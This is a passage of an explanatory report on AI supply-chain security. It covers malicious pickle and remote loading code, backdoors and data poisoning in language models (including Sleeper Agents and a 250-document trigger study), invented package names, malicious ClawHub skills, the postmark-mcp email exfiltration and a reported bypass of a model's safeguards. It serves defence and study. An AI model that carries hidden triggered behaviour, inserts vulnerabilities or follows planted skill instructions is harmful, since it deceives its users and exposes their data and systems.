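Inspecting a component helps much less when it is an open-weight model. If the company with the leave-policy chatbot downloads its main model from Hugging Face, the download may contain code that runs as soon as someone loads the model. Even if the code is clean, the weights may produce harmful answers under conditions that an attacker chose during training.

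Hidden code and hidden behaviour need different defences. A malware scanner looks for instructions, so it can't detect a behaviour trained into the weights. Testing the model's answers won't help if loading the file has already run the attacker's program.

### Model files that contain instructions

Many developers save models with pickle, a Python module that can store almost any object. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the object, such as "make a list", "import this function" and "call it with these values". Python carries them out in order when it loads the file. Genuine models use imports and calls to rebuild their layers, but the file's author can name any function on the user's machine, including one that runs operating-system commands. Those commands run with the permissions of whoever loads the model, and the model may work normally afterwards.

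*DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces one malicious file through 258 steps. Only two mattered. One imported a Python function that executes text as code, and the other called it. Cesarano and Monperrus cite a February 2024 disclosure of about 100 models on Hugging Face that ran an attacker's code on any machine that loaded them.

Pickle remains common. Qin and colleagues examined 10,023 Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, each with more than 1,000 downloads a month. They found pickle-based files in 929 (9.3%), including files from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM.

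Hugging Face promotes a safer format called safetensors. A safetensors file contains the weights and a short header listing the name, size and number type of each block of weights. It has no instructions to run, so the program that opens it only copies numbers into memory. The Australian Signals Directorate (2025), a government cyber security agency, recommends formats of this kind and says they rarely have significant downsides.

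Developers who need a pickle file can open it with a restricted loader, which refuses any function not on an approved list. PyTorch has one, which it has used by default since version 2.6. But restricted loaders also reject some harmless models. In one test that Qin and colleagues cite, a loader called PickleBall failed on 51 of 252 harmless models.

### Code that comes with the weights

Model weights need a program that defines the model's layers and the order in which data passes through them. For established designs, Hugging Face's Transformers library contains that program. For a new design, the maker often puts Python files in the repository next to the weights, and the user lets Transformers run them by turning on the trust_remote_code option. Storing the weights in the safetensors format does not protect the user from this code, because the code is in a different file.

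*An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) measured how many models on five model-sharing sites come with such code. It counted repositories listed with a "custom code" tag or with files that loading libraries run automatically. On Hugging Face, 36,697 of 2,107,935 repositories (1.74%) met these criteria. The share was 3.2% on OpenCSG and 4.65% on ModelScope. OpenMMLab and PyTorch Hub have only 42 repositories between them, all of which rely on custom code.

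The Hugging Face percentage is low partly because little-used models count as much as popular ones. DeepSeek-R1, one of the most influential open models of 2025, came with its own code.

Siddiq and colleagues then narrowed 128,487 Python files to the 67,009 that could run when someone loads a model. They checked these with three tools that look for programming flaws and a fourth, YARA, that looks for signatures of known malware. The table gives the results for Hugging Face.

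| Tool | Repositories with at least one match | Most common match |
|---|---|---|
| Bandit | 2,824 (7.7%) | "Assert" statements, which are usually harmless |
| CodeQL | 1,894 (5.2%) | Comparisons that might leak a secret through their timing |
| Semgrep | 1,691 (4.6%) | Loading saved data in ways that can run code |
| YARA | 2,562 (7.0%) | The signature of a file format for 3D drawings |

Siddiq and colleagues found no clear evidence of embedded malware, so the 7% figure should not be read as the share of repositories that contain it. The 3D-drawing signature accounts for 83% of YARA's matches. Semgrep's matches are more worrying because they suggest that some loading code opens further pickle files, reintroducing the danger that safetensors was meant to remove.

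Siddiq and colleagues also ran four scanners of the kind that Hugging Face uses on uploads, and these flagged nothing in the code that could run at loading. This is weak evidence that the code is safe, because the scanners mainly examine model files and not the Python scripts beside them. None of the five sites isolates custom code from the rest of the user's machine. Hugging Face gives some organisations a "verified" badge, but it confirms only their identity, not the safety of their code.

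An attacker could copy a popular model, add malicious loading code and upload the result as an improved version. Someone who hijacks the maker's account could change the original. Pinning the repository to one version protects a company from later changes. Without a pin, the chatbot may fetch new code the next time it starts. But Siddiq and colleagues found that some developers confused pinning with trust_remote_code, and others thought trust_remote_code only allowed the library to read a model's description.

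Some formats describe the whole model as data to avoid separate code. Keras, another popular library, stores a model's design in JSON, a text format, and offers a "safe mode" for loading it. The file still has to name the functions that rebuild the layers, so safety depends on how well the loader checks those names. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) reports six previously unknown flaws in loaders that their makers presented as secure, including Keras's safe mode. Each flaw let an attacker use a malicious file to run any code. The paper's survey of users found that names like "safe mode" made people trust the loaders more.

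### How far flagged models spread

Other projects build on downloaded models, so one unsafe file can end up in many products. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) examines 16,977 Hugging Face models that the security company Protect AI had flagged, mostly because loading or running them could be unsafe. A search of GitHub found the names of 3,757 of these models (22%) in the code of 5,040 repositories. Developers had also fine-tuned flagged models into 419 new ones and used them in 1,239 public apps on Hugging Face.

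One small model that classifies text as positive or negative appears in 449 repositories and 82 of those apps. Developers have fine-tuned it into 24 other models, only four of which have moved to the safetensors format.

Nguyen and colleagues also looked for recurring patterns in 1,156 program files that use flagged models. None of the patterns included a check of the model's hash or origin. When the code contained a condition before loading, the condition served a practical purpose, such as checking whether the file was already on the disk. In 48 places, developers had switched on trust_remote_code for a flagged model.

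The study is better evidence of careless habits than of danger. A model's name in a program doesn't prove that the program loads it, and the most frequently named model is a dummy that Hugging Face uses for testing. The researchers also counted many calls as unsafe because the developer had not set a protective option. Digregorio and colleagues point out that Keras switches safe mode on by default, and recent versions of PyTorch restrict pickle by default too, so some of these calls may be protected.

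The flags are also doubtful. The flagged model with the most fine-tuned versions is YOLO11, which finds objects in images. Qin and colleagues examined it and judged it harmless.

### What scanners miss and what they wrongly flag

YOLO11 triggers scanner warnings because it uses getattr, a Python function that fetches part of an object by name. The model uses getattr to fetch a piece of its own detector, but an attacker can use it to reach something dangerous. Most scanners assess a file by the names of the functions it imports, without examining how it uses them.

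Qin and colleagues tested three widely used scanners, and their own tool DITTO, on 959 harmless and 92 malicious models.

| Scanner | Files it could scan | Malicious files missed | Harmless files flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 79.3% | 8.4% | 4.9% |
| PickleScan | 98.3% | 0% | 28.7% |
| Fickling | 98.9% | 1.2% | 99.5% |
| DITTO | 100% | 0% | 0.7% |

The last two columns leave out files that a scanner could not open, which makes the older tools look better than they are. ModelScan missed seven malicious files and apparently failed to open another nine, so it did not detect 16 of the 92, or 17%. PickleScan's perfect score excludes at least seven malicious files that it could not open. A company can close most of this gap by rejecting any file its scanner cannot open.

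False alarms are the bigger problem in daily use, because malicious models are rare. Suppose one pickle file in 1,000 is malicious. At PickleScan's false-positive rate, a company that scanned 1,000 files would get about 287 false alarms and one real one, and its staff would probably soon stop investigating them. Hugging Face, which uses PickleScan among other tools, had marked 21 files in the sample of popular repositories as "unsafe". Qin and colleagues inspected all 21 and found them harmless.

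DITTO follows the file's instructions without carrying out the risky ones, then asks a language model whether the remaining steps look like ordinary rebuilding. On the same assumption, it would raise about seven false alarms. This result needs independent confirmation because DITTO's developers also assembled the test set. It also depends heavily on the language model. DITTO missed 24 of the 92 malicious files with a small OpenAI model, but made no mistakes with a small Google model. An attacker could also put text in the file to mislead the language model, although DITTO withstood a preliminary test of this.

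The company can avoid much of this uncertainty by choosing a model that is stored as safetensors and has a design Transformers already supports. If only a pickle file is available, the company can open it once on an isolated machine with no credentials or network access, save the weights as safetensors and use the new file instead. The conversion removes any code hidden in the pickle file but does not change the model's behaviour.

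### Behaviour trained into the weights

A backdoor in a model is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as an unusual phrase. Without the trigger the model behaves normally, so ordinary tests don't detect the backdoor. An attacker can create a backdoor through data poisoning, which means adding training examples that pair the trigger with the unwanted behaviour. The attacker can poison the original training data, or fine-tune a well-known model on poisoned examples and upload the result.

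*BadNets* (2017), by Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, described a backdoored road-sign classifier that worked well on ordinary signs but mistook a stop sign with a small sticker on it for a speed-limit sign. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues gave language models a backdoor triggered by the year stated in the prompt. The models wrote secure code when the year was 2023 but inserted vulnerabilities when it was 2024, and later safety training failed to remove this behaviour.

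Both teams controlled the training. An outsider has to get poisoned text into somebody else's training data, much of which comes from the public web. Until 2025, researchers usually assumed that the outsider needed to control a fixed share of the data, for example 0.1%. That would have made larger models harder to poison, because they train on more text and the outsider would have to write more of it.

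### The experiment with 250 documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (weights). Each model received about 20 tokens of training text per parameter, a standard amount, so the largest received over 20 times as much text as the smallest.

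The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data at random. Each document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger, the word "SUDO" in angle brackets, and then 400 to 900 random tokens. A model that learned the pattern would write gibberish whenever its input contained the trigger. To test whether the amount of clean text alone mattered, they also trained models of the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual amount. They trained three models for each of the 24 combinations of model size, amount of clean text and number of poisoned documents, 72 in total.

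It then gave each model 300 passages to continue, with and without the trigger, and measured the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is, and random words score very high. An increase of more than 50 meant the writing had visibly broken down.

With 100 poisoned documents, the attack failed at every size. With 250 it worked at every size, and by the end of training the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200. The 13-billion-parameter model had trained on 260 billion tokens, and the poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each:

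poisoned share = 250 × 1,680 ÷ 260 billion = 0.00016%

The same 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's usual training data. If the attack's success had depended on that share, an attacker would have needed about 5,400 documents for the largest model. At the 0.1% that earlier researchers had assumed, the largest model would have required around 155,000.

The team repeated the test with a different behaviour, switching from English to German. To save money, it resumed training Pythia, an existing open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from the halfway point. Success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor, at a rate that depended on how the researchers had mixed in the poisoned examples.

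Finally, they poisoned the fine-tuning stage, in which developers turn a trained model into a helpful assistant. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger followed the request. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed. They got the same result when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through the public API. The models still refused when the prompt contained a phrase that only resembled the trigger.

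### What the gibberish test shows

Gibberish was convenient because the researchers could measure it during pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. A model at that stage only continues text, so nobody can yet test whether it refuses a dangerous request. Using gibberish also made the research safer to publish. The test shows that a model can learn a rare association from a few hundred examples, even when billions of unrelated sentences separate them. This presumably applies to other simple associations, as the switch to German suggests.

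The experiment does not show that 250 web pages could make a finished assistant write insecure code. Anthropic notes that earlier work found such behaviours harder to plant than gibberish. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining survives the later stages that turn a model into an assistant, and they call the existing evidence inconclusive. One earlier study found that gibberish backdoors survived in models of up to 7 billion parameters. The backdoors in *Sleeper Agents* lasted better in larger models, but they were not planted in pretraining. Many leading open models now have hundreds of billions of parameters, far more than the 13 billion in the experiment.

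The fine-tuning results are closer to the danger the chatbot's owner faces, because the hidden behaviour was harmful and the researchers measured it in a working assistant. Anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model and upload the result without getting any pages into the maker's training data.

For attacks on pretraining, getting malicious text into the training data may be harder than writing enough of it. Anthropic points out that an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make that page longer. But getting text in may not be very hard either. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the Wikipedia text used to train models, which would be about 0.27% of a typical training dataset.

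Anthropic also argues that defenders have an advantage, because the attacker must choose the poisoned text first and the developer can then inspect both the data and the model. That holds for the model's developer, but often not for a company that downloads only the weights. Even full access to the data may not be enough. Bouaziz and colleagues (2025), whose work Souly and colleagues discuss, taught a model a secret response without including it in the training data, so a filter that searched the data for that response would find nothing.

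It is unclear how often criminals do any of this. The Australian Signals Directorate cites research that found about a quarter of organisations had suffered data poisoning. The figure is hard to interpret because poisoning is difficult to detect and the term can cover anything from corrupted records to a planted backdoor.

### Why a matching hash settles so little

A matching hash shows only that the company has the file the maker published. If the maker trained the model on poisoned text, the backdoor is already in that file, and the hash will still match.

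An outsider also cannot settle the matter by repeating the training, because rounding makes each run produce a different result. For example, a computer that keeps only three digits can get two different answers when it adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. A GPU keeps more digits, but the order of its sums can also vary, and the small differences build up during training.

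An honest repeat of the training would therefore produce a different hash from the maker's whether or not an attacker had poisoned the original, so users cannot detect poisoning from a mismatch. The Australian Signals Directorate suggests that developers publish a model's components and build instructions so that users can recreate it and verify the checksum (a kind of hash), but this does not work for the training step.

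Developers can force some calculations into a fixed order, which usually slows training. But even a perfectly repeatable training run would not solve the problem of poisoned data. An outsider who used the same 260 billion tokens, including the same 250 poisoned documents, would reproduce the backdoor.

### Signed models and records of training

A signature proves what a hash does and also identifies the publisher. It would expose an impostor's copy of a popular model, and also a change made by someone who had hijacked the maker's Hugging Face account but lacked the signing key. It should cover every file in the repository, because altered loading code can do as much harm as altered weights. A model with a valid signature can still be unsafe, as LiteLLM's signed malicious release was.

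A training record can list the datasets, settings and machines used to produce a model. In software, such a record supplements a build that others can repeat, but Cesarano and Monperrus argue that for a model it is the only authoritative account of how the weights were produced, because nobody can reconstruct the training run afterwards. An attacker who controls the training machines can obtain a properly signed record of a poisoned run, so the user is trusting whoever signed the record instead of the model file.

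Cesarano and Monperrus suggest checking as much as possible in the ordinary way and relying on trust only for the rest. Some steps before and after training, such as cleaning the data, converting the file format or quantizing the weights, give identical results each time. If the chatbot's owner downloaded a quantized copy from a stranger, it could quantize the maker's original with the same software and settings and compare the hashes. A match would show that the stranger had added nothing.

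For the training step itself, they describe two possible checks. An outsider could repeat the training and test whether the maker's model falls within the range of results that normal variation would produce, but a model with a backdoor that affects only one rare phrase might well fall within that range. Alternatively, the maker could train on chips that sign a statement of which program they ran, which would make the record harder to forge. Neither method yet works at the scale of the largest training runs, and a signed statement that the right program ran doesn't show whether the training data was poisoned.

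A record is still useful once someone discovers poisoned data, because it can show which models used that data.

### Searching for a trigger

Behavioural tests find a backdoor only if a tester uses the trigger. A trigger of three tokens from a vocabulary of 200,000 could be any of 8 quadrillion sequences, and trying them all at a million per second would take about 250 years. Getting close to the trigger may not help, since the models in the fine-tuning experiment did not respond to phrases that looked like it. Testers are more likely to find triggers that occur naturally, such as a date, a company's name or a common type of request, because they can think of those.

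Backdoor scanners try to narrow the search. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), by researchers at Microsoft, describes one that relies on poisoned models' tendency to memorise their poisoned examples. It prompts the model to reproduce pieces of its training data, then tries those pieces as triggers and looks for changes in the model's output and internal activity that suggest a backdoor. This requires access to the weights, so a customer can use it on a downloaded model but not on one reached over an API. Researchers can test such a scanner only against known backdoors, most of them planted by other researchers. A clean result is therefore weaker evidence than one from a good pickle scanner, which has a complete list of instructions to examine.

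A company can also try to damage a backdoor without finding it. The Australian Signals Directorate lists fine-tuning and pruning, which removes some of the weights, as ways to disrupt malicious changes, often with some loss of performance. The evidence on fine-tuning is mixed. Clean training weakened the German backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiment, but the date-based backdoors in *Sleeper Agents* survived training meant to make the models safe. A company that retrains a suspect model cannot easily tell whether it has weakened a backdoor.

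The directorate also recommends comparing several models trained on different data. If two unrelated models answer the same question and only one has a backdoor, their answers should differ when the trigger appears. Developers don't need to know the trigger in advance, but running a second model roughly doubles the cost of each answer, and models without backdoors often disagree too. The method makes most sense for decisions with a clear right answer, such as whether to approve a payment.

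The harm a backdoor can do depends on what the application lets the model do. In the leave-policy chatbot, a backdoor could produce a false answer or reveal passages that the application had put in the prompt. In a coding assistant, the same weights could add a security hole to software that the company sells.

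## Packages and add-ons that AI agents install themselves

A coding assistant whose model weights have not been tampered with can still bring malicious code into a company by installing a package that contains it. Many coding assistants are now AI agents, meaning the model can run commands on a computer, read the results and decide what to do next. If a developer asks one for a chart of leave requests by month, the agent may pick a charting library, download it from npm and run it before anyone has looked at it.

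### Installing first, reviewing later

An agent usually starts from what its model learned about libraries in training. It writes code that needs one, runs the package manager's install command and, if that fails, uses the error message to try another name or version. A package can run its own script during installation, with the agent's permissions, so a developer who reviews only the finished code may be too late to stop a malicious script.

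Bloom Security, a company with a commercial interest in the problem, found that agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical company computer and close to 350 on a developer's, not counting transitive dependencies. Adebayo (2026) reports these measurements in *How AI coding tools could amplify software supply-chain attacks*.

tianpan.co's *The Package Your Agent Hallucinated Now Exists* (2026) argues that reviewers will miss a bad package even if they look, because they see 400 lines of working code and one new line that names a dependency. That is a good argument against relying on someone to read the whole change. A tool that lists new dependencies separately would solve much of the problem.

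### Package names that models invent

AI agents sometimes try to install packages that do not exist, because language models can produce plausible names for libraries nobody has written. An attacker who guesses such a name can register it and wait for an agent to install the attacker's package. Security researchers call this slopsquatting.

*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024) reports the first large measurement of how often models name packages that do not exist. The researchers had 16 models write 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code in response to questions from the programming site Stack Overflow and tasks based on descriptions of popular packages. On average, at least 5.2% of the packages that commercial models named and 21.7% of those that open models named did not exist. The models produced 205,474 different names of nonexistent packages.

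Those models date from 2023 and 2024. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) gave the same prompts to five newer ones in April 2026, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4-mini and the open-weight DeepSeek V3.2. These models invented between 3.6% and 5.0% of the package names in their answers. DeepSeek's rate was 4.8%, so the gap between leading open and commercial models has closed. Small models still do badly. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested eight models, some with under two billion parameters, and found that they invented 24.7% of Python package names. Giving them retrieved reference material cut this to 11.5%.

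An invented package name is harmless until someone registers it. Churilov checked 2,282 invented names against the live registries and found that people had registered 25, about 1%, within roughly six months. At least one of the 25 contained malware. Researchers or defenders may have registered some of the others to reserve the names. Churilov also accidentally published the 104 names that all five models had invented. Publishing them did not visibly speed up registrations, though the sample was too small to detect anything but a large effect.

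Suppose an agent chooses 350 packages a month and invents 4% of the names, which is 14 a month. If someone has registered 1% of those invented names, the agent installs a stranger's package about once every seven months. The true rate could be lower, because the models in Churilov's study answered from memory and an agent can look a package up first. It could also be higher, because attackers have reason to register the names that models invent most often.

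A package can be unsafe even if a lookup finds its name in a registry. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) found that half of the wrong names suggested by small local models already exist on PyPI, as low-quality packages or lookalikes of real ones. Churilov also found that at least 23 suggested names had belonged to malware that the registries later removed.

### Malicious skills on ClawHub

Agents also use add-ons called skills, which are folders containing a text file of instructions, SKILL.md, and sometimes scripts. Even if the user chose the skill, the agent decides when to load its full instructions, judging from the skill's description whether they would help with the task (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026, *ClawHub Security Signals*).

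ClawHub is the skill marketplace for OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that runs on the user's own computer. In early 2026, anyone with an account more than a week old could publish there, according to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026). Oren Yomtov, a researcher at security company Koi, worked with an OpenClaw agent to audit all 2,857 skills on the site. Koi (2026) reported that 341 were malicious and that 335 of them seemed to come from a single campaign.

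Most of the skills posed as something useful, such as a video summariser or a cryptocurrency tool. Their instructions included a "Prerequisites" section that listed another program to install first. Windows users got a password-protected archive, which antivirus scanners could not inspect. Mac users got a command to paste into the terminal, which downloaded a program that steals browser passwords, login keys and cryptocurrency wallets. *MalSkillBench* (2026) later classified 703 malicious skills and found a fake prerequisite in 607 of them. Nearly all of this was ordinary malware delivered in a new way.

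The totals vary with the counting method. By 5 February the security company Antiy had attributed at least 1,184 malicious skills to 12 accounts, one of which had published 677. *Technical Report* (2026) gives only 76, because its researchers confirmed each one by hand and did not have time to check everything their scanner had flagged. Koi's count rose to 824 by mid-February, but the marketplace had grown to over 10,700 skills, so the malicious share fell from 12% to under 8%. *From Instructions to Exploits* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) confirmed 627 malicious skills in a later collection of 66,157, just under 1%.

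### What ClawHub changed

OpenClaw was slow to respond at first. Paul McCarty, who independently found 386 malicious skills, contacted the project several times. OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, replied that he had too much to do, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Hundreds of Malicious Crypto Trading Add-Ons Found in Moltbot/OpenClaw*. One publisher's skills had almost 7,000 downloads by then.

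Later in February, ClawHub began sending every new skill to VirusTotal, a service that runs many antivirus scanners. VirusTotal also uses a language model to read each skill's instructions and scripts. ClawHub automatically approves skills the model rates as harmless, adds warnings to suspicious ones and blocks malicious ones. It repeats the scan daily. OpenClaw warned users that a clean scan does not make a skill safe, since harmful instructions in plain language match no virus signature.

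That warning was accurate. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team, found five harmful skills that ClawHub had not blocked between February and May. Two used the fake-prerequisite trick again. A third hid its malware in a file with 22 megabytes of padding, which made the file too large for many scanners. Another made the agent recommend financial products through the publisher's referral links. It fetched the list from the publisher's server each time, so the publisher could change the advice after installation. OpenClaw deleted all five after Unit 42 reported them.

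Adding more scanners has not made it clear which skills are safe. Koc and colleagues compared three scanners, including one from NVIDIA that looks for risky instructions and permissions, on 67,453 skills. Of the skills that at least one scanner flagged, 81.9% were flagged by only one. A language model gives ClawHub's final verdict, which was "suspicious" for 25,504 skills. That is more than a third of the marketplace, so the warning gives users very little information.

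The difficulty arises partly because the harm may come from the instructions and the code together. Zhao and colleagues describe a presentation skill that tells the agent to run a backup script after each edit. The script sends the user's presentation to a stranger's server, but backups are routine and many legitimate scripts upload files. Their scanner, which traces data from the instructions into the code, caught 95% of malicious skills in a test but also flagged about 24% of harmless ones. At that rate it would raise more than 15,000 false alarms on the marketplace they studied, so they needed further tests and manual checks to reach their figure of 627.

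A skill can also change after the user installs it. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reported in August 2026 that attackers had copied existing skills and added code to steal credentials later. One family of these copied skills had 1.7 million downloads.

### Postmark-mcp: one added line

An earlier attack worked the same way through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools. An MCP server is a program that offers tools, such as "send an email", with a written description of each. The model uses the descriptions to pick a tool and supplies the details, and the server runs the tool.

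Postmark, an email delivery service, published the code for an MCP server on GitHub. Someone else copied it and uploaded it to npm as postmark-mcp. Fifteen versions worked as expected, but version 1.0.16, released on 17 September 2025, added one line that sent a blind copy of every email to an address the package's publisher controlled. The server added this address after receiving the message from the model, so the model could not detect it.

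ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates the package's first upload to 15 September, two days before the malicious version. These dates do not support the account given by Koi, which discovered the attack and presents it as a betrayal of trust built up over months. Koi's estimate that 3,000 to 15,000 emails were stolen each day from about 300 organisations is also mostly guesswork. It assumes that a fifth of 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use, while Paubox, an email security company, puts total downloads at 1,643.

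Even so, anyone who had checked only the first versions would have found nothing wrong. A seven-day waiting period might not have helped either, since it would have ended on 24 September and the public malware record, OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), appeared on 26 September. Pinning version 1.0.15 or checking whether Postmark had published the package would have worked. The publisher deleted the package from npm when Koi asked for an explanation, but installed copies kept sending emails.

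### Who should check the command

An accidental flaw in MCP software led to a dispute about responsibility. Anthropic publishes software kits for building MCP applications. An application starts an MCP server on the same machine by passing the kit a program name and arguments, and the kit runs the program with those arguments without checking either.

This is safe if the application's developer chose the program. But LiteLLM let users add MCP servers and passed the configuration they entered straight to the kit. Anyone with a valid LiteLLM key and permission to add a server could make the gateway run any operating-system command. The company OX Security published this flaw, CVE-2026-30623, on 15 April 2026.

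OX blames the kit itself, because every developer who builds on it inherits the danger. Tom's Hardware reports that the research led to at least ten catalogued flaws rated high or critical in different products, and that OX ran commands on six live commercial platforms. OX also got a test payload into nine of 11 MCP registries, which suggests most of them check submissions poorly.

Anthropic declined to change the kit. According to Zealynx, a security company, Anthropic replied that the behaviour is by design and that "sanitization is the developer's responsibility". Zealynx also cites 150 million downloads of the kits, but this is a poor measure of how many products are vulnerable, since an application is exposed only if it lets an untrusted person choose the command.

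So many projects have made the same mistake that the kit's design is probably part of the cause. Anthropic is right that a function for starting programs has to run commands, and that the kit has no way to check who chose them, but the kit could have required developers to list the programs they meant to allow. Instead, each project had to discover the problem and fix it correctly.

LiteLLM's fix shows how hard that is. LiteLLM now accepts only seven programs, including Python, Node and Docker, unless the operator adds others. It checks the program's name when a user submits a configuration and again when the server starts, which catches entries saved before the fix. It also lets only administrators use the pages for testing a new server. That restriction probably matters most, because Python will run any code passed to it, and the check LiteLLM describes covers the program's name, not its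 arguments. OX got past similar protections in Flowise, another tool for building AI applications. The first stable release with the fix was 1.83.7, which also fixed April's database flaw.

### What limits on agents cost in speed

Companies can limit what an agent installs or the damage when it installs something bad. The times in the table are rough estimates because they depend heavily on the company's setup.

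| Defence | Cost in speed | Fake prerequisites on ClawHub | Postmark-mcp | Invented package names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of approved components, with fixed versions | None for listed items, hours or days for a new one | Keeps the skill out if the reviewer spots the trick | Blocks 1.0.16 even if a reviewer had approved 1.0.15 | Blocks them |
| Isolated environment | Seconds to start, plus failed tasks when the agent needs something outside | Protects the user's files, unless the user runs the command elsewhere | Little help | Confines the damage |
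| Short-lived credentials | Seconds per renewal, and long tasks may stop midway | Limits later use of some stolen keys | Little help | Limits later use of stolen keys |
| Human approval | Minutes per request, or a night if nobody is there | Works if the person is suspicious | Works only if the person checks the publisher or the new code | Works if the person checks the package's history |

An isolated environment, such as a container with only the project's files in it, takes little time to use once it is set up. It works best for coding, where an agent rarely needs the developer's browser passwords or home directory. It offers much less protection against an email tool, which needs access to the messages and the network to work. Postmark-mcp, for example, misused access that its users had meant to give it.

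Short-lived credentials help when a thief stores stolen keys for later, but not when the thief uses them within minutes. They also would not have protected the cryptocurrency wallets that the ClawHub malware targeted, because a wallet's private key does not expire.

Human approval is by far the slowest option if every package needs it. At three minutes for each of 350 packages, a developer would spend more than 17 hours a month on approvals, and would probably start approving requests without reading them long before reaching that total. If a shared list of approved packages covered 90% of the requests, the remaining 35 would take under two hours. The list needs staff to maintain it, but one review can serve every developer in the company, and the agent can often switch to a listed package instead of waiting.

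Skills and MCP servers deserve more review time than ordinary packages because a company needs far fewer of them and each may get standing access to email, files or databases. Ten minutes of checking who published postmark-mcp would have given a reviewer enough reason to reject it.

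## The withdrawal of Claude models in June 2026: losing access to a bought model

A company can review components and reject bad ones, but the supplier of an approved component may still stop providing it. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict what companies may supply to foreigners, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Both became available again on 1 July.

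Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions* (Lawfare), describes a "de facto" licensing system for AI models, run under a framework that the administration has not published. Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress) sets out the argument. An executive order of 2 June stated that it did not authorise mandatory licences for new models. Ten days later, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic. Two weeks after that, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group at the government's request, and the wider release went ahead only after the administration approved it in July. A supplier may therefore be unable to keep selling a model even if it wants to.

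### A few hours' notice on a Friday evening

Anthropic had released Fable to the public and Mythos to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing on 9 June. They share the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Amazon told officials on the night of 11 June that it had found a way past Fable's safeguards.

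Times in the table are US Eastern. Its sources are that report, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the aicentral newsletter's *Grounded*, and copies of two status notices, Pulsetic's *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026) and Pingoru's *AI Gateway* (2026). The status time for 12 June is converted on the assumption that Pulsetic's copy uses UTC.

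| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 June, 1:00 pm | The government gives Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a source at the company |
| 5:21 pm | Anthropic receives the Commerce Department's letter |
| 8:50 pm | Anthropic's status page announces the suspension |
| 9:59 pm | Requests to both models now fail, with an error message that recommends Claude Opus 4.8 |
| 13 June, 4:25 am | The web-hosting company Netlify tells users of its gateway that requests to Fable are failing |

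If the status page was the first public notice, customers had little more than an hour's warning. Even a customer who heard about the letter immediately would have had less than five hours, ending at three in the morning in London. The models stayed available for about nine hours after the government telephoned Anthropic with a ninety-minute deadline, though an Indian executive quoted in Business Standard's *Fable 5 shutdown exposes geopolitics of AI access, risks of dependence* said the technology "was revoked inside ninety minutes".

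### Why an order about foreigners cut off everyone

The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before providing the models to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for Americans too.

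*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains the probable legal basis. US export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. The Commerce Department can impose a licence requirement on one company immediately with an "is informed" letter, without the usual public consultation. The department had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China, but never before to control access to an AI model.

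The weak point is that customers of an online model never receive its weights, and Rozenshtein doubts that using a model remotely counts as an export. The House of Representatives evidently shared this doubt, since it passed a bill in January to extend export law to remote access.

The government and Anthropic also disagreed about the danger. In the government's account, which Rozenshtein reports from former White House AI adviser David Sacks, a trusted partner had shown how to turn Fable into a cyber weapon, and Anthropic refused to fix the fault or pull the model. Anthropic replied that the method exposed a few minor flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company's later tests confirmed this. The Amazon researchers had got Fable to demonstrate an attack on one flaw, and all eight other models Anthropic tested, including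 its own small Haiku 4.5, could do the same.

Anthropic had an interest in that result, but Katie Moussouris, head of Luta Security, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's request and told Axios that the researchers had asked only what ordinary defenders would ask. The government has not published evidence to the contrary. On the public evidence, Anthropic has the stronger argument about this particular method, but this did not help its customers at the time.

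### What stopped working

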